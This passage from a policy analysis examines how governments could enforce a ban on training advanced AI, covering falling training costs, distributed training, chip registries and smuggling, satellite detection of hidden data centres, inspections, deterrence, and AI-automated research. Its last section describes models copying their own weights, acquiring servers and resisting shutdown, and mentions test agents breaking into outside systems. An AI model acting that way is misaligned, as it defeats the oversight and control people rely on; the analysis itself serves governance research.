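| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 H100s | 6.7 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
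| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 H100s | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 6.7 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 100 H100s | 10.9 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 16 H100s | 12.6 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

These figures are calculations, not forecasts, and they assume that progress continues at a constant rate during the ban, that small clusters benefit as much as large ones, and that the operator knows the best methods. They also assume that nobody gets faster chips or trains for longer than 90 days. An operator who trained for a full year would have four times as much computation and, at a threefold annual rate of progress, could start about 15 months earlier.

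A vastly more capable model is easier to ban at first because it is further out of everyone's reach. If training it takes a hundred times the resources, it stays out of reach for another 4.2 years at the slowest rate in the table, but only 1.1 years at the fastest. This is one of the few ways greater capability makes enforcement easier, and it only helps a government that acts before anyone has trained the model.

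Governments could respond to falling costs by lowering the limits. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do this immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the United States and China both have to agree. But if the chip limit fell threefold each year to keep pace, it would drop from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the search for hidden facilities would fail before the other parts of enforcement, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

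### Whether small clusters get the same gains

The assumption that small clusters benefit as much as large ones is doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

Individually, most of the innovations cut the computation needed by less than half. Combining the innovations reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying their separate effects gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they did not test, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Earlier work had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023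 at 22,000-fold.

The researchers think scale explains most of the gap. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, beat the LSTM by a wider margin as the models grew. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. When the researchers extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone increased efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. Together with smaller improvements, these changes increased efficiency about 3,360-fold, or roughly 2.1-fold per year.

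If this is right, developers made much of their measured progress by spending more on a few inventions that work best with large budgets. An operator limited to 100 H100s cannot do that. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the operator would need 18 years instead of 6.7 to reach the banned model in the example.

That figure is probably too reassuring. The small-scale result concerns training runs of around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, whereas 100 H100s, a small cluster in treaty terms, can perform 3 × 10^23 in 90 days. The researchers also extrapolated their trends across several orders of magnitude and did not test improvements in data or post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the dependence on scale as proven, and models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a developer lacks the computation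 to exploit them. Ho is more cautious, pointing out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which suggests that better data can help even when computation doesn't grow.

The evidence suggests that the waits in the table are more likely to be too short than too long for small clusters. It also suggests that a ban on large training runs would slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention may look unimpressive in a small experiment and prove useful only at scale. Developers who could not run large experiments might never discover that such an invention works.

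### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

The calculation is about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A ban on such a capability gets harder to enforce every year. The same isn't true of a ban on the most capable models of the day, like the world-ranking criterion in China's draft export rules, because the leading developers can use better methods to train even more capable models.

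*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes how greater efficiency gives more people access to an existing capability but also lets the largest investors achieve more. If efficiency improves equally for everyone, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computation stays a hundredfold behind. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest facilities, where a government can most easily see them.

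This gives governments some warning, and defenders may be able to use the leading models to prepare before everyone else catches up. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after newer models push it out of the top ten. If a treaty limited new models to the capability of the best existing ones, the leading developers would stop pulling ahead while smaller ones kept approaching the limit. After a few years, many organisations might be able to train a model just below it, and any of them could break the ban with little extra effort.

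At present, followers catch up faster than the formula suggests. The largest Chinese training runs use about a twenty-fifth of the computation in the example. For that gap, the formula gives a delay of 2.9 years at a threefold rate, 1.8 years at a sixfold rate and more than nine months at a sixtyfold rate. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for open Chinese models on cyber tasks, which is shorter than any of these delays.

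Part of the discrepancy may come from poor estimates of computation, or from the choice of cyber tasks as the measure. But followers can also read what the leaders publish, hire their former employees, and distill their models, which the formula doesn't account for. Distillation cannot take a developer beyond the abilities of the model being distilled. If nobody had trained the banned model, followers would probably take much longer to reach its abilities than they now take to catch up with an existing model.

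This applies only if all the leaders stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the current frontier within a couple of years.

### Spreading the training over many sites

The limit of 16 H100s is based on the assumption that an operator needs all the chips in one place. Twenty clusters of that size would cost about $10 million and could together perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. Using them together would be illegal, because the MIRI draft would count them as one cluster, but a government would have to notice that they were connected.

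In ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. For a model with 50 billion weights, each exchange involves about 100 gigabytes. Sending that much over a gigabit internet connection takes 13 minutes, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Newer methods avoid most of the waiting by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites then need an exchange only every few hours, which is quite practical over the internet.

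In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect showed that training on widely separated machines works at a moderate scale. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is six times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval but about a seventeenth of the level at which it bans training.

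Memory limits make it harder to train large models this way. In the simplest version of the method, every site has to hold the entire model and the working data for training, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per weight. The MIRI draft limits unmonitored clusters to the memory of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, which is enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights. An operator can split a larger model between sites, but then the sites have to communicate much more often.

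Barnett suggests that governments could also lower the chip limit, use intelligence agencies, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it. Cloud companies could look for signs of training on their own machines. Ansari reports that software has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers were not trying to hide it, but the accuracy falls when a customer divides the work between several providers. For now, secret distributed training looks feasible for a model near 10^24 FLOP and very difficult for one that needs a hundred times more. As the cost of training dangerous models falls, more of them will become feasible to train in secret.

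### Gaining capability without training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to a 2025 estimate that Ho cites in his post, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training computation.

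A tenfold saving would shorten the waits in the table by 2.1 years at a threefold annual rate and by 1.3 years at a sixfold annual rate, although some estimates of algorithmic progress already include part of this saving. The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which would restrict the extra training that teaches an older model to reason. It would not restrict running a permitted model for longer or prompting it better, since neither changes the weights.

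This can achieve only so much in secret. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large clusters can produce them, and these would already be under monitoring. But inspectors would then have a harder job. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would permit inference while making training impractical with 2025 methods, but this would not prevent dangerous inference. Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference, because much of the process is inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights.

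### Restricting research

If governments cannot keep lowering the limits, they have to slow the progress that makes the limits obsolete. Barnett thinks holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. The restrictions in the MIRI draft would cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for distributed training, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

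Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here because progress does not always come gradually enough for governments to adjust. In one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that limits on computation would become irrelevant.

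Enforcement would begin with researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI, few enough for a government to keep track of many of them. He lists 28 ways of checking compliance or supporting it. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants, and software could review the companies' code. Whistleblowers could earn rewards like those from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

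Scher expects that making research a crime would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would make every wait in the table ten times as long. An operator with 100 H100s would then need 67 years at the slowest rate and 18 at the fastest. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first and a secret state programme could recruit some of the best people.

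The main practical objection is that much of this research is hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft would leave twice that amount unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. However, developers report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so someone working in secret could produce plenty of ideas and still not know which were worth using.

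How much a research ban matters therefore depends on where progress comes from. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear only at scale, a ban on large training runs would prevent many of them, and governments could leave most small-scale research alone. If progress comes mainly from better data and many small improvements, a ban on training will last only if research is banned too, and that research would be the hardest to find.

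A research ban would also affect far more than dangerous projects. An efficiency improvement that helps someone build a prohibited model can also cut a hospital's computing bill. Officials would have to decide which papers count as advancing general capabilities, and researchers might avoid whole subjects to be safe. Some of Scher's methods are intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. He acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening.

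In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face a stronger constitutional challenge than a ban on publishing weights, because a research paper is plainly speech. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. Whether the act is constitutional remains unresolved. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The precedent shows that Congress can pass such a law, but it gives less reason to expect that the information will stay secret.

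Critics also worry that a state with the power to track researchers and inspect their computers would use it for other purposes. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than any inspector would have. Only people who think superintelligence is likely and close will find that reply persuasive. For everyone else, the harm to science and civil liberties is more certain than the benefit, and governments would find it hard to justify a research ban before they had much stronger evidence of the danger.

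Even a government willing to accept these drawbacks could enforce the ban much better against companies than against other states. A company has employees who may report it and investors who want to avoid prosecution. A state can classify its research and refuse to admit inspectors, though its refusal may be meant to protect unrelated military secrets. If AI systems take over most of the research, the state will also need fewer people who might reveal it.

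## Finding hidden computing power

When a state turns inspectors away, other governments must find out on their own whether it is training a banned model. Researchers and code are easy to hide, but large training runs still need chips, electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the policing of chips into three tasks: preventing violations on chips that governments already monitor, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that remain unmonitored. As training gets cheaper, a small facility is more likely to be enough for a violation. In that case, they expect the tools for the first two tasks to still work, but the search for hidden chips to fail.

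### Watching chips in declared facilities

In a declared facility, inspectors would have physical access to the chips. Tamper-proof cameras would record the rooms, instruments would measure power and network traffic, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. As a last resort, somebody could cut the power to the whole site.

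Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work at any threshold because inspectors watch each chip individually. A lower threshold covers more facilities and raises the cost, but doesn't make any one chip harder to watch. However, they consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. The last resort also depends on the host government, whose police control the gates.

Some of the proposed equipment has not been built yet. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long, are available now. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations still needs basic development and has no working prototype.

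Engineers have proposed three designs for such a meter. One scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a per cent. Another design routes all the chip's traffic through a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. The third and cheapest design would adapt the performance counters already in H100s. Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because engineers built those counters for debugging.

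Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If the companies started in 2027, a treaty would have to rely on human inspectors and external instruments until sometime between 2032 and 2035. Ansari also argues that it would be enough for inspectors to be able to tell that someone had tampered with a chip, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply, and that governments should not demand tamper-proof chips.

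### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply that memory. Regulators could therefore register each chip at the factory, track it through testing and packaging, and allow its sale only to a monitored facility. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could try to halt its production.

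Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if a violation needs few chips, though thieves could more easily divert a small number in transit. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. If simpler factories could one day make the chips a violation needs, they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

China makes some AI chips of its own, which an American or Taiwanese registry would miss, though the quantity is small for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, and says the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. But Ansari warns that chip-making may become less concentrated by the time the monitoring hardware is ready.

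Registration would be most useful if it started soon. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total stock of computing power grew at the same rate, chips made before a registry opened would make up 40 per cent of the stock after one year and 16 per cent after two. Governments that waited a year to open a registry would have 2.5 times as much unregistered computing power to find.

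### What smuggling reveals about chip tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results are the best available evidence on how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. An organisation with all of these chips in one place could perform 10^27 operations in about six weeks. The chips are probably spread among many buyers, though, since individual sales range from a handful of chips to several thousand.

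Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to sell, which gave a median of 700,000. Both estimates rely on some of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and chose a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court.

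Customs records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The largest alleged schemes involved companies that bought chips openly. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that American officials began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026, more than a year after the investigation began, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US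 Tech Policy Roundup*.

Smuggling on this scale shows that chip tracking misses many chips when the destination country doesn't help. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them. If China joined a treaty, its own police would also look for unregistered chips. American policy has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there.

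### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check can show whether it is still there. In the leading method, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a built-in cryptographic key, so that another chip cannot easily answer for it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometres away.

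The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports compulsory checks, gives a median of 60 miles. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not to identify a building. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary might still be able to fake a chip's location.

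Researchers have demonstrated these timed checks on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That would total at most $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of the chips.

Nvidia already has a different system, Fleet Intelligence, in use. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as software that customers install on their servers to send readings to an Nvidia cloud service. By Nvidia's count, it covers more than 100,000 chips. If each equals two or three H100s, that is only around 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside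 the United States. It did not give a starting date or explain exactly how it would check locations. Only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips can confirm their identity cryptographically through the tool.

Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A companion measure, the Match Act, would tighten controls on chip-making machines.

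The Chip Security Act would help governments find diverted chips but would not stop those chips from working. The act does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, according to a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety, which supports the act. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in an approved data centre in Johor could be training a banned model for a customer in another country, and only monitoring the chip's use would reveal that.

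### Searching for chips that are already hidden

Tracking new chips doesn't account for those that disappeared before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide (probably measured in H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch's notes). Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to an owner and attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the chips in the last two groups, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

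That limit is very rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the total that might be missing. It is also easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch had located facilities holding just 15 per cent of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

A data centre must use electricity and give off heat, so investigators can look for both to find the rest. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for three sizes of facility, with the training computation each could perform in 90 days under the previous section's assumptions.

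| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks similar | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, often with cooling towers | Some factories, cryptocurrency mines and large campuses | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses | 3 × 10^23 |

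A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so one that does stands out in satellite images. Software written by the researcher Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in such images found every site above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below 10 MW. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities, because many more data centres draw that little power. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW.

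Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this figure depends on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Concealment makes facilities of every size harder to detect, and they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

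How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Satellites would have a good chance of finding the 320,000 H100s that would reach Aguirre's cap if run for 90 days, but would almost certainly miss the 320 that would reach MIRI's in the same time. Enforcing MIRI's limit would depend on chip records and on people willing to talk.

To train a vastly more capable model in 90 days with today's methods, a developer would need 16 million H100s, or four-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's count. Nobody could assemble that many in secret, but this protection would gradually disappear as training needed less computing power and the world's stock of chips grew.

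Informants may be the best hope of finding small sites. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But a small site has few employees who could report it.

### Whether rivals would let inspectors in

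If a satellite image or an informant points to a suspicious building in a rival's territory, somebody has to look inside. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and that the other state may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Governments may fear that a fruitless search would embarrass them and invite one in return. For AI, Scher suggests search warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country has approved.

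The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections only gradually. In 1963 they failed to agree on how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered no more than three. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. In the SALT I agreements of 1972 they agreed to rely on satellites and other remote methods, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Scher points out that arms treaties up to New START repeated this promise. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced regular inspections on each other's soil. American inspectors then spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a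 plant in Utah.

AI negotiators could follow the same order. They could begin with a limit high enough to enforce by satellite, and later station inspectors at the few plants that package advanced chips. Counting chips at the plant gates would be much like counting missiles, and would reveal little about what anyone did with the chips.

Inspecting data centres would be more intrusive than inspecting missiles at Votkinsk, where the inspectors didn't need to know a missile's target. An AI inspector has to know what the chips are computing, which might include military work or a company's unpublished weights. Each side would also have to trust the measuring equipment. After American legislators proposed location checks in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure, and Transformer suggests the proposal fuelled their concerns. The designers of the sealed monitoring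 processor recommend basing it on open-source security components, which engineers from both countries could examine.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Secret AI training could involve far fewer people, which would leave fewer who might expose it.

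Rival governments are most likely to accept inspectors if each fears the other's secret programme more than it values running its own. More capable models would increase both that fear and the temptation to cheat. A government would have a very strong reason to cheat if it expected a banned model to win wars, but little reason if it expected the model to be uncontrollable.

### Deterring a state that breaks the agreement

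Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider what should follow detection. The other parties could publish the evidence, stop supplying chips and chip-making machines, impose wider sanctions, or resume their own training. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, with cyberattacks at first and strikes on data centres if necessary. Such a threat might be credible against a large, visible site but would be useless against one nobody had found. An attack on a nuclear power over a mistaken report could also start a war.

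How well a threat deters violations depends on the chance of discovery as well as the penalty. Suppose a state gains G from a violation that isn't discovered in time and loses L from one that is, and the chance of discovery is p. The state gains on average from breaking the rule if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. If p is 25 per cent, Epoch's median guess for chip smuggling, the loss has to be more than three times the gain to deter a violator. If p is 90 per cent, a loss of just over a ninth of the gain is enough.

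The gain from a vastly more capable model could be so large that no economic sanction would outweigh it, so better detection would do more to enforce a ban than harsher penalties. Detection also has to come early. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989. The delay did little harm because the station was still unfinished. A training run, by contrast, might last 90 days, after which the state has weights it can copy and hide. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance how to respond in the first few weeks after an alarm. They could, for instance, require the host to admit inspectors within days, and suspend all chip deliveries automatically if it refused.

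## What changes when models can do research and act alone

Licences, inspections and threats of sabotage work by changing what people decide to do. They become less effective if a model can do the work of the people a government is watching, or can keep running without anyone choosing to run it. Greater capability could also make voters and generals less willing to give a model up, but it could help officials catch people who break the rules.

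### Research by inference alone

Restrictions on AI research depend heavily on tracking researchers. Barnett argues that such restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. These systems could find better training methods through inference alone, so there would be no large training run for an inspector to discover. Scher and colleagues worry that the resulting algorithms could make up for limits on hardware.

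The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored could run a model about the size of Kimi K3. If the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, it needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the 16 chips could generate about 8,000 tokens a second at a tenth of their peak speed. That is enough for 160 AI agents to write continuously at 50 tokens a second each, although memory might limit the number.

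But agents also have to test their ideas, and a secret cluster running many of them would have little capacity left for experiments. The weights would take up most of the cluster's memory, so the agents would have to stop working whenever an experiment needed the cluster.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

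The team found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

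The evidence therefore now shows a sustained acceleration, but its size is much less certain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

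If overall progress becomes twice as fast, methods could be improving more than twice as fast. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more computation and half from better methods. If the total rose to 1.9 times its old rate and computation contributed the same amount as before, methods must have improved 2.8 times as fast. Training costs that had been falling threefold each year would then fall 22-fold. In the earlier example, an operator with 100 H100s would wait 2.4 years to train the banned model instead of 6.7, provided that the new methods reached the operator and worked on a small cluster.

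The second condition is doubtful. Anthropic's agents can try their ideas on some of the largest clusters in the world, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains of the past decade appeared only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes feedback, in which AI helps build better AI, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. METR found strong signs of feedback at a company whose computing power was still growing. Nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating if an effective ban on large training runs stopped that growth.

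Employees' reports from Anthropic also hint that something besides labour limits research. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company was progressing only about twice as fast. They may have been waiting for experiments to finish, but they may also have overestimated their gains, or the newest model may have arrived too recently to affect the scores. METR still saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

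People still direct AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers describe a path in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project alone, and finally completes whole research cycles. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the industry is between the first two stages. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

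These numbers create a problem for the MIRI draft, which would let people keep using models that predate the treaty. That was a fairly safe concession for the models of 2025, but the later a treaty comes, the better the permitted models will be at research. To stop people from using them for forbidden research, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training. Barnett mentions detecting forbidden work and verifying that chips run only approved models. Both methods would have to cover even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

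A research ban that relies on interviewing scientists will weaken as models improve, so enforcement will have to depend more on limits on chips. Those limits may work for some time if large experiments remain necessary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, says there are reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up.

### Copies that nobody controls

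A ban on using a model applies to the people who use it, but a future model might run without a user. Barnett describes future systems that could acquire computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. Many such systems might spread without being able to cause large-scale harm. If a dangerous one spread, officials could not deter it with the threat of prison. They would have to find the machines it was running on and get their owners to remove it.

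The UK institute, AISI, has tested simplified versions of the component skills. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of eleven tests, and two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. Models did worst at the later stages, and AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete a whole sequence of actions without anyone noticing.

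The need to succeed at every stage of a sequence offers a lot of protection at first, but that protection can shrink quickly as systems improve. A system with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, but at 90 per cent per stage it would do so 66 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative and leave out the chance that the system is discovered.

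AISI also had no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That finding is reassuring, but it predates the 2026 incidents in which agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. Escaping from a test is still much easier than surviving independently. An agent whose model runs on its developer's servers stops working when the developer cuts it off.

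A fully independent copy of a model would need its own servers. For a model of Kimi K3's size, renting sixteen H100s for a year would cost roughly $280,000 to $420,000 at 2025 prices, and the cloud company could switch them off at any time. Ordinary malicious software avoids this problem by running on its victims' computers. Conficker, a self-spreading program that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later, even though security experts had largely cut it off from its makers. Today's leading models are too large to hide on home computers, but a smaller model with the same abilities might not be.

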